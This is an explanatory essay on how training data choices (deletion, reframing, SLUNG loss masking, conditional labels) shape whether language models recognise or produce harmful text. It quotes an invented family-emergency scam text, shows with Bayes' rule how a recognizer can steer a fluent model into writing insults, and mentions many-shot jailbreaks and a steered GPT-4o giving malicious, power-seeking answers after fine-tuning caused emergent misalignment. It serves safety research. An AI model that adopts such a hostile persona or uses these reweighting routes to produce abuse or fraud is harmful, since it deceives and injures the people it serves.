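# Learning about harmful material versus learning to reproduce it

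## What is the difference between knowing about harmful text and producing it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse, fraud, propaganda and instructions for crimes. Developers want a model that can tell a user whether an email is genuine or why a slogan is offensive, but that doesn't write fraudulent emails or offensive slogans itself. What developers do with harmful text before training affects both how well the model recognizes such text and how readily it produces it.

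Take an invented text message:

> Hi Mom, I dropped my phone in the sink and this is my new number. I can't get into my bank app and I have a bill due today. Could you send 840 dollars? I'll pay you back Friday.

Suppose a web page shows this message with nothing around it. A developer who finds the page in the training data can keep it, or delete it, or have another model rewrite it as a consumer warning:

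> Some fraudsters text parents from an unknown number, pretend to be their child with a broken phone, and ask for money for an urgent bill. Parents can check by calling their child on the old number before they pay.

Deletion (called "filtering" in many papers) means removing harmful documents or passages from the training data. Reframing (called "recontextualization" in some papers) means rewriting a harmful text so that it explains or discusses the material instead of enacting it.

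From the kept page, a model could learn the message's wording, the voice of a harried son or daughter, and the order of the moves, which are an excuse for the unfamiliar number, a reason why the child can't pay, a deadline and a promise of repayment. But nothing on the page indicates that the message is a fraud. A model trained on thousands of such messages and no discussion of them could write another one but would have little basis for calling it a scam. A model learns nothing from the deleted page, so if the developer removes every page like it, a worried parent who pastes the message into a chatbot may get a poor answer. The warning identifies the message as a scam, explains the trick and gives a way to check, but it also lists the moves. A model that has learned those moves from the warning, and has learned from innocent pages how grown children text their parents, plausibly has most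 of what it needs to write the original message.

Developers commonly delete harmful text from training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered out sexually explicit and similar content, redacted personal information, and then gave the model separate safety training. Developers also commonly rewrite text, though usually for reasons other than harm. *ReScraper* (2026) presents a tool that improves the quality of web pages by keeping, deleting, editing or rewriting each one. It rewrites pages whose educational content is too garbled to repair by cutting, since deleting them would lose the information. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case for rewriting harmful pages.

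### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, training tries to make this sum small:

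$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In next-token prediction, each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that occurred. Pretraining this way produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the first line of the message to Mom, it may well continue with the bill and the money, whether or not anyone wanted a scam. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it again.

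Pretraining takes so much text that developers rely on web crawls, mainly Common Crawl, a public archive. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. A crawler collects whatever people have posted, including comments that strangers leave under other people's articles. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found about 373,000 pages with comment sections in a sample from a late-2025 crawl, and about 84,000 of them let visitors post without an account.

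Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a language model grade three million web pages and sorted the troubling ones into two kinds. "Toxic" pages promote harm or help with it, and "topical" pages discuss it, as a news report or a health leaflet does. They graded 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic. FineWeb and C4, which other researchers had made by filtering Common Crawl, were still 3.9% and 2.1% toxic. Topical pages made up 10.6% of FineWeb. So the web already holds plenty of text like the consumer warning, and a developer who deletes only toxic pages keeps it.

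### Four senses of knowing

To "know about" the message to Mom can mean at least four things:

- recognizing it, as when a user pastes it in and the model flags it as a likely scam;
- explaining it, which includes saying why the deadline and the new number are there;
- producing one when somebody asks;
- producing one unasked, for instance when a user only wanted help with a friendly text to a parent.

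Researchers test for knowledge and production of harmful text separately, and the result of one test is weaker evidence about the others than one might expect. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) measures recognition by testing whether a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, can separate toxic comments from harmless ones. It measures production by giving the model the beginnings of texts and scoring how toxic its continuations are. A good probe score means that the information is present inside the model, but the model might still fail to tell a user that a comment is toxic, let alone explain why.

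A model can also be better at producing material than at explaining it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that models that often outperformed people at generating text and images did worse than people at choosing the right answers on the same tasks and at answering questions about generated material. Those models are long out of date, but the proposed explanation still applies to pretraining: the objective directly rewards reproducing the training text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.

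The four senses can be sorted into capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it, steers it or trains it further, and it covers recognizing, explaining and producing on request. Propensity is what a model tends to do by default, which includes producing scams unasked and refusing requests. An assistant that declines to write the message to Mom may still be able to write it, and a user who asks for it as a scene in a crime novel may get the text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same two terms. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code directs providers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (make things up), as well as capabilities.

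*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats the difference mathematically, as one between capability and propensity. A capability is monotonic, meaning that more of it never lowers the chance of success at a task that needs it. With a propensity, success is likely within some interval and less likely on either side of it. For example, a model with too little suspicion misses scams, while one with too much flags even genuine texts from a daughter with a new phone. The paper also argues that existing tests often confuse propensity with capability or with a refusal mechanism. Counting how many scams a model writes on request has this problem, because a model that can't write them gets the same score as one that won't.

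Confusing "won't" with "can't" matters because "won't" is easier to change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) shifts models along scales from −3 to +3 using only a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. If harmful propensities respond the same way, a safe default gives little protection against someone who writes the right instruction.

The distinction between producing harmful text on request and producing it without being asked is less clear for a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 snippets from web pages in two and had six base models continue the first half. The output was rated toxic 76% of the time after a toxic opening and about 10% of the time after a safe one. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers cut each snippet where the models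 were most likely to continue with something harmful. For toxic openings, they also graded the opening and continuation together, so the opening alone could lead to a toxic rating and widen the gap. Still, one would expect more toxic output after toxic openings from a system that has learned to continue documents in the same style.

### Content and force

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which helps explain how the scam differs from the warning, or a slur from a report of it. Content is, roughly, what the words literally mean. Force is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asserting, asking, ordering or threatening. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content, that the door is shut, but differ in force. Often the words alone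 don't determine the force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

When a man says "They are vermin" about some group of people and means it, he is committed to that claim. A journalist or court witness who reports "He said that they are vermin" repeats the clause with the same content, but she is committed only to his having said it. Philosophers treat quotation under the related heading of use and mention. The idea that the same content can be expressed with or without commitment to it goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who spoke of "assertoric force", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion.

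Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, used the name "the Frege point" for the observation that "a proposition may occur in discourse now asserted, now unasserted" and still be the same proposition. Ordinary inference depends on this. In the argument "If the number is fake, the message is a scam; the number is fake; so the message is a scam," the speaker doesn't assert that the number is fake in the "if" clause, but does in the next clause. If the content changed between the two, the argument would rest on an ambiguity and prove nothing.

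Geach adds two qualifications that matter to anyone who rewrites harmful text. First, some reporting phrases still commit the writer to the reported claim. Someone who writes "He pointed out that they are vermin" asserts both that he claimed it and that it is true, and "the fact that" has the same effect. Second, readers of printed nonfiction presume that the author asserts any sentence that stands by itself between full stops and can be read as an assertion. If the disclaimer for a long quotation is three paragraphs back, each quoted sentence therefore looks just like the original. Maini and colleagues guard against this by telling their rewriting model to make each sentence safe to read in isolation.

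Mendu and colleagues found that their software graders had difficulty with "reporting" pages, which relay someone's hateful words without endorsing them. On a combined accuracy scale from 0 to 1, their small page classifier scored 0.85 for toxic pages overall but only 0.51 for toxic pages about hate and violence.

Some philosophers reject the clean separation. Schmitz and Mras, in their *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, describe Peter Hanks's objection that whatever can be true or false must take a position on how things are. In his view, a proposition has force from the start, and an "if" or a theater stage cancels it. Critics reply that if force holds a proposition together, canceling it should make the proposition fall apart. Hanks answers that cancellation removes nothing, and that such contexts contain more than a plain assertion. This dispute is about human thought and speech,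 so it cannot settle how a neural network stores what it learns, but it raises the possibility that a model could learn the assertion and the canceling frame separately, and then lose the frame.

The hypothesis worth testing is that reframing a harmful text changes its force but keeps the content that somebody could use to do harm. Maini and colleagues describe their aim similarly, as keeping the factual information and adding context. Saying that reframing keeps all the content would be too strong, because the consumer warning leaves out the sink, the 840 dollars and the actual phrasing, and adds advice about calling the old number.

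Two questions follow. The first is which harms come from a text's force, meaning what someone does by issuing it, and which come from its content. A threat frightens because someone issues it, so the same words in a court transcript threaten nobody. Harmful artifacts are texts like this, which do damage by being produced, sent or published, and the message to Mom is another example. Know-how is precise factual or procedural content that would help someone carry out a harmful act. Working instructions for a nerve agent would be as useful to a reader in an essay deploring chemical weapons as in a manual, if the essay kept the steps.

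A model trained on text may or may not learn the difference between asserting a claim and reporting it. The training formula doesn't mark which of the two a sentence is doing. When "vermin" appears in "He said that they are vermin", training raises the probability of "vermin" after those words, just as it does after "They are" in a direct assertion. Only the context differs, and the model can use it to keep the cases apart, or what it learns from one may carry over to the other.

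Small words that reverse a sentence's meaning do not always change a model's answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not". These were errors in answering prompts, and models might handle negation better when learning from training text.

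Labelling training text as false may not stop a model from believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented documents that supported a false claim. Each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It made little or no difference for more plausible falsehoods, even though models easily spotted the notice when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy. The experiment tested factual beliefs, not abuse or fraud.

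## Can a model be trained to understand harmful text without learning to write it?

Ordinary pretraining can't show a model a harmful sentence without also training the model to write it. When a model writes, it draws each token from the same probabilities that training adjusts, so it becomes more likely to write whatever it learns to predict. A notice at the top of the page, like those in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, doesn't change this, because the loss still covers every word below the notice.

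The effect compounds over a long text because the probability of writing it word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token in a 50-token scam message a probability of 0.5, its chance of writing the whole message is about one in a quadrillion. At 0.95 per token, the chance is about one in 13.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that a model in training first learns to predict each token from the words before it, then uses that token as context for predicting the words after it. The loss at the token's own position measures only the prediction, while whatever the model learns from reading the token is reflected in the losses on later tokens. So a developer who wants a model to understand harmful text without learning to write it could try removing the loss on harmful tokens while keeping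 them as context.

### How SLUNG works

This is the idea behind SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), the method that Wang and colleagues propose. Suppose a forum page contains the comment "They are vermin", followed by "A moderator removed this comment for dehumanizing refugees". A classifier scores each sentence for toxicity, and each token $x_i$ gets a label $l_i$, which is 1 if its sentence is high-risk and 0 if it isn't. The model then reads the whole page, and training minimizes

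$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]}\,\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\,f(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$, and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise. Low-risk tokens, such as those in the moderator's note, get the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens the function $f$ replaces it, and Wang and colleagues try two versions:

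- Masked SLUNG sets $f$ to zero, so training pushes the probability of the harmful token neither up nor down.
- Unlikelihood SLUNG sets $f = \log(1 - p(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which pushes the probability down.

If the model gives "vermin" a probability of 0.2, the ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.6, and training reduces it by raising the probability. The unlikelihood loss is $-\ln 0.8$, about 0.22, and training reduces it by lowering the probability. Masking removes the loss at that position.

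The model can still learn from the harmful comment, because it attends to the comment when predicting the moderator's note. Predicting "dehumanizing" is easier if the model's internal representation of the comment encodes what kind of comment it is. Training therefore adjusts how the model processes "vermin", but only in ways that help it predict the harmless words that follow. If a page were entirely toxic, the model would learn nothing from it, because masking would leave no harmless words to predict.

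Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) ran a very small, clean test of the mechanism in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on company emails. They added an odd three-word phrase to 100 of the emails and a conspicuous watermark sentence to the end of each of those. Without masking, the model produced the watermark 75% of the time when a prompt contained the phrase, and it wrote the phrase spontaneously in 6% of samples. When they masked the loss on the phrase, the model produced the watermark 89% of the time and never wrote the phrase spontaneously. The model had learned to respond to words that it didn't write, but responding to a fixed cue with a fixed sentence is much simpler than understanding abuse.

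### The toxicity experiment

For the main test, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and reran the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text mixed in. The Reddit documents had all failed the toxicity filter that OLMo's developers used, so the model had seen little text like them. But the classifier rated only 34 million of the tokens as definitely toxic, with 81 million possibly toxic and 97 million not toxic. Masked SLUNG ignored the loss on both the possibly and the definitely toxic tokens. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalized only the definitely toxic ones and trained normally on the rest, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones too had slightly harmed the model.

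The three comparison models were one trained normally on all the Reddit text, one trained only on its non-toxic sentences, and the original OLMo, which was trained on none of it. To measure how toxic the models' writing was, the researchers scored 2,000 continuations from each with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. To measure recognition of toxic text, they trained the linear probe on 8,000 comments and tested it on 2,000 others.

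The model trained normally on everything wrote significantly more toxic text than any other. Both versions of SLUNG wrote less of it and were better at recognizing it. The original OLMo wrote the least but was the worst at recognizing it. This ranking held after the models were briefly trained as assistants.

Training on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain must have come from the toxic sentences and not from familiarity with Reddit's writing style. This result supports keeping toxic text in some form, but it is not direct evidence about reframing. None of the models trained on a version that explained the toxic sentences, so the experiment does not show whether a good explanation could teach recognition as well as the original does.

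In shorter runs, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. With more of it, the masked models got better at recognizing toxic text but also wrote somewhat more of it. The increase was much smaller than under ordinary training, and some of it may come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed. Unlikelihood made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text (a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1 with masking, where lower is better), presumably because it also penalized Reddit's style in general.

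Wang and colleagues describe their goal as models that understand high-risk text "without being able to generate it". Their SLUNG result is good evidence of what these models write by default, but weak evidence of what someone could get them to write, because they tested the models with greedy decoding. This method always picks the most probable next token, so a slur with a probability of 0.3 never appears as long as some other word has 0.31. Kosireddy and Lucas avoided greedy decoding because earlier work had found that it misses many of the passages a model has memorized.

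### Dropping names and keeping facts

The other SLUNG experiment used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They then asked the models the questions, which contain the names, and had GPT-4o judge whether the models' answers were correct.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
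|---|---|---|---|
| None (original OLMo 1B) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary, names included | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model scored high on names because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models mostly avoided the names. When asked what a certain author is best known for, they began with "She is best known for" and named the right genre. Removing the reward for writing names was enough to make the masked model avoid them, which is a little surprising because nothing in its training penalized them.

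So a developer can suppress a particular form of words and keep many of the facts that go with it, though fully correct answers fell by about a quarter with masking and a fifth with unlikelihood, compared with ordinary training. But the experiment suppressed only the names, so the models still trained on the facts in the usual way. It doesn't show that a model can learn a fact without training to state it, and other work suggests that this is hard. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), models trained with medical tokens dropped from the loss scored near chance on medical exam questions. SLUNG therefore suits slurs, where the developer wants to suppress the words themselves, better than know-how, where masking a nerve agent's name would not stop the model from learning to write the steps for making it.

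Developers already mask losses at a much larger scale to stop models from reciting their training data. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the "goldfish loss", which leaves scattered tokens out of the loss. It leaves out the same tokens each time a passage recurs, so the model never learns the passage from end to end. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model that had seen each passage 128 times. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the model's recitations mostly scored above 0.95 after ordinary training and stayed below 0.4 with the goldfish loss, which did not reduce benchmark performance. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues used a variant to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and also found that it strongly suppressed word-for-word recall.

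These results make it more likely that masking would also work in large models, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. But masking one copy of a sentence doesn't affect what a model learns from other copies. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), a model with 405 billion parameters still memorized slightly more as training went on, probably because it had learned the masked tokens from Wikipedia during its original pretraining. Insults mostly consist of common words in common patterns, so most of their parts will also appear elsewhere in a model's training data.

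### Learning to write harmful text under a label

A mask also doesn't stop a harmful sentence from affecting what the model learns to write next. Suppose "They are vermin" is followed by "so we should keep them off our streets", and the classifier flags only the first part. The model still learns to follow the first part with the second.

Yuan and colleagues studied a version of this problem, using wrong words instead of harmful ones. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with other words that fit the preceding text, which made the model worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on exactly those words did not reduce the damage. Marking each replaced word as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage, since the model could take the mark into account when it predicted later words.

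Conditional training puts marks of this sort on harmful text. In an early and influential version, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had a classifier score every sentence for toxicity, and put a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. For a document with sentences $x^1, \dots, x^n$ and labels $c^1, \dots, c^n$, training maximizes

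$$\log p(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

This formula applies to bad sentences exactly as it does to good ones. The model trains to predict every word of an insult, so it learns to write insults, but after the "bad" label. When someone uses the model, the developer starts the text with the "good" label. The harmfulness tag in Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* is a similar method.

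In a model of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, Korbak and colleagues found that the average toxicity score of unprompted text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels. The same classifier assigned the labels and graded the output, so another grader might find a somewhat smaller reduction. The model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one on general language tasks. Labels worked better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced only for the last half or the last tenth.

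Korbak and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training from scratch. In the toxicity task, the resulting model resisted hostile prompts best, by a wide margin. But it did very badly on an ordinary test of predicting the last word of a passage. This suggests that the small drop in performance Wang and colleagues saw could grow if a developer applied the penalty throughout pretraining.

The labels did not protect the model completely. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would bring out offensive replies, the toxicity of the replies kept rising and showed no sign of leveling off, although it stayed well below that of an ordinary model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that helps to explain why context has so much power. If nobody supplies a label $f$, a model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is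 continuing:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context})$$

As an invented example, suppose that "vermin" has a probability of 0.3 in bad text and 0.001 in good text. If the context implies a 2% chance that the text is bad, the overall probability of "vermin" is about 0.007. If a few hateful sentences in the prompt raise the chance of bad text to 80%, the probability of "vermin" rises to about 0.24. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence whether the model treats the text as good or bad. Korbak and colleagues supply a label for this, but it is a single token in the same stream as the prompt, and a long hostile prompt can plausibly outweigh it.

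Castillo and colleagues respond by moving the labels out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model reads 844 kinds of label through a separate channel that the text can't alter, and it resisted hostile prompts that defeated other steering methods in comparable models. This gives whoever operates the channel more reliable control, but they could presumably also use it to request toxic text.

Lee, Han and Yun (*Mark, Don't Erase*, July 2026) labelled knowledge related to biological weapons by putting a special token before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model to give the real answer to hazardous questions when the token came before the answer, and to refuse when the token was absent. Users of the finished model never get the token. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9%,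 mostly because it refused. Its average score on general and biological knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals alone lowered the hazardous score further, to 1.9%, but also lowered that average to 47.9%.

Here the developers deliberately trained the model to produce the hazardous answers and changed when it gives them. Users gained nothing by typing the token into a question. But Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights private, and say they did not set out to defend against an attacker who has them.

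They also left the special token out of the loss, as SLUNG does with toxic words, so the model learns to react to the token without learning to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested this choice separately on a 120-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the version trained with the label left out of the loss behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical version trained with it included. According to the paper, the reason is still poorly understood.

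### From recognizing to writing

SLUNG avoids training on harmful words, which conditional training doesn't, so one might think that SLUNG takes away the capability where labels only manage it. There is a limit in principle to how far this can go, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{toxic}) \;\propto\; p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{text})$$

The factor $p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{text})$ is a recognizer that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. The factor $p(\text{text})$ is a language model. Multiplying them and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 defines a generator of toxic text, even if nobody trained either of them to write such text.

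Suppose that a fluent model gives a certain insult a probability of 0.01 as its next sentence, and spreads the other 0.99 over harmless sentences. A recognizer scores the insult at 0.95 and each harmless sentence at 0.01. Then

$$p(\text{insult} \mid \text{toxic}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0194} \approx 0.49$$

An insult the model would have written 1% of the time now appears about half the time. Squaring the recognizer's scores before multiplying goes beyond Bayes' rule and favors toxic text more strongly. The products are then $0.9025 \times 0.01 = 0.009025$ for the insult and $0.0001 \times 0.99 = 0.000099$ for everything else, so the insult's probability rises to about 0.99. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

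Work on controlled text generation has relied on this identity for years. *GeDi* (2020) uses it in both directions. A model that writes text to fit a label can serve as a classifier, and the classifier's output can then guide what another model writes. *FUDGE* (2021) combines a language model with a classifier that estimates from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have some attribute. Wang and colleagues cite it among methods for making output safer, but the calculation is the same for any attribute.

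This is a problem for SLUNG because it provides both factors when it succeeds. The better the method works, the better a linear probe on the model's internal activity separates toxic from harmless comments, and the model remains fluent. Wang and colleagues did not test whether someone could use the probe to make the model write toxic text, and they leave resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to future work. Until someone shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that SLUNG mostly reduces a model's tendency to write harmful text and leaves much of its ability to do so.

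How much they have kept depends on the harmful text's initial probability. If unlikelihood training had lowered the insult's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the same recognizer would raise it only to about 0.009, or to about 0.47 with squared scores. Squaring also magnifies the recognizer's mistakes, so a harmless sentence that wrongly scores 0.95 gets the same boost as the insult. Long technical text is even harder to produce this way. A model that never learned a working procedure assigns the exact steps a tiny probability, and the recognizer would have to distinguish a correct procedure from one that only looks right.

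Reweighting requires a model's probabilities, which chatbot users usually don't see, so a company that keeps its weights private can get real protection from a change in propensity alone. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute both factors or fine-tune the model on the text that SLUNG kept out of the loss.

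## What does a model copy from a harmful text?

SLUNG and conditional training change how a model trains on a harmful page, whereas reframing changes the page itself. When a developer turns the message to Mom into a consumer warning, the speaker changes from a harried child to a calm adviser. How much this helps depends on what a model picks up from a text besides its wording and facts. It might pick up the text's stance, which is the attitude expressed toward the content, such as endorsing, mocking, reporting or condemning it. It might also pick up the text's voice, which is the kind of speaker or author it implies.

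### Guessing who is writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model can infer what sort of author probably wrote the text so far and continue as that author would. For example, to predict well what follows "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to estimate what else someone who believes this would say, even though hardly anyone does.

Andreas demonstrated the idea with a small network and an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. Each article listed ten statements by a single unnamed author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. After training, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal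 state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. So the network had learned to represent reviewers' attitudes without labels, and it used that representation when writing.

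In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can take on a truthful persona. They fine-tuned a model on true answers to questions about common misconceptions and then asked it unrelated questions of the same kind. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered them to 10%. Learning a fact about blood types doesn't teach a model about the climate, so they conclude that the model had shifted toward a more or less truthful kind of author. They also note that part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, because many of the questions have a false premise and a model can score well by learning to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers still lowered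 it to 31%.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to chatbots. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the effect of training on a prompt and reply, they ask what sort of character would reply that way, and expect the assistant to become more like that character. They are unsure how complete this account is.

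### Adding up the voices

In symbols, let $c$ be the context, $w$ the next word and $v$ a voice. Then

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_v p(v \mid c)\; p(w \mid v, c)$$

Castillo and colleagues use this sum with labels in place of voices. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, with "concept" in place of "voice", to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

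Suppose that hostile authors write 5% of documents and that 40% of their documents open with a certain sneer, compared with 1% of everyone else's. Suppose also that the next sentence is an insult with probability 0.2 if the author is hostile and 0.001 otherwise. Before the model has read anything, the chance of an insult is

$$0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

After the sneer, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the author is hostile:

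$$p(\text{hostile} \mid \text{sneer}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.68$$

After one sneer, the chance of an insult rises to $0.68 \times 0.2 + 0.32 \times 0.001$, or about 0.136, which is roughly twelve times what it was before.

Now let a developer rewrite half of the hostile documents as explainers that quote the same sneer just as often and then discuss it. Explainers and hostile authors are now equally likely to be behind the sneer, so the chance that the author is hostile falls to 34% and the chance of an insult to 0.068. Other choices give different results:

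| What the developer does with half of the hostile documents | Chance that the author is hostile, given the sneer | Chance that an insult follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 68% | 0.136 |
| Deletes them | 51% | 0.103 |
| Rewrites them without the sneer | 51% | 0.103 |
| Rewrites them, quoting the sneer but no insults | 34% | 0.068 |
| Rewrites them, quoting the sneer and then an insult with probability 0.1 | 34% | 0.102 |

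In this example, reframing works better than deletion only if the explainers contain the sneer, because the sneer then becomes weaker evidence that the author is hostile. A consumer warning that leaves out the scammer's wording changes how the model continues that wording no more than deletion would. An explainer that quotes one insult after another also loses most of the advantage, because the model learns from it that explainers write insults too.

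These numbers are illustrative, and the example is simplified. Real models have no fixed list of voices and only approximate the sum. An explainer usually introduces a quotation before giving it, so the quotation's context differs from that of a bare sneer. A model that distinguishes the two contexts would benefit less than the fourth row shows. Post-training also changes which voice a model starts from.

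In the example, reframing makes the model less likely to adopt the hostile voice but doesn't change the 0.2 rate at which that voice produces insults, unless losing half the examples has made the model worse at the voice. The account therefore predicts a change in propensity and little change in capability. As with conditional training, a hostile prompt can bring the insults back. If two sneers in a row count as independent evidence, they raise the chance of a hostile author in the original data to 99%. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of competing explanations of a prompt falls toward zero as examples accumulate, though their proof assumes a simplified kind of text and a model that fits it exactly. *The Persona Selection Model* explains "many-shot" jailbreaks this way, arguing that a prompt full of examples in which an assistant obeys harmful requests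 is overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys them.

### A toxic persona inside GPT-4o

The best-known evidence that large models contain something like a hostile voice comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The paper investigates what changed inside versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad advice or insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

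The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" at a time from a large dictionary. It learned 2.1 million features from the activity of the GPT-4o base model on pretraining text. The researchers ran the same 44 test questions through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To find out which of these affected behavior, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes.

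The feature with the strongest effect responds most to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, for example, it named unlimited control over everybody's lives. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that turning the feature down made the malicious models behave better. This almost completely suppressed bad behavior in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering strongly enough to produce bad behavior sometimes made the text incoherent or caused it to break off.

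Two further results fit the sum over voices well. Turning up the toxic persona alone made the bad-advice training texts easier for the model to predict and almost all the good-advice texts harder. A model that trains on bad advice can therefore reduce its loss just by giving more weight to this voice. The persona also led the model to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors, which suggests that the model stores this voice at least partly apart from its factual knowledge.

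The evidence is mixed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of eight toxic characters. None of the characters reproduced the answers of models fine-tuned on insecure code. The paper concludes that such fine-tuning breaks down the assistant character instead of replacing it with a toxic one. Testing eight invented characters can't rule out every toxic voice, but the result counts against the simplest explanation, that bad training just strengthens one villainous character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues themselves found ten features that affected the behavior, several of them related to sarcasm.

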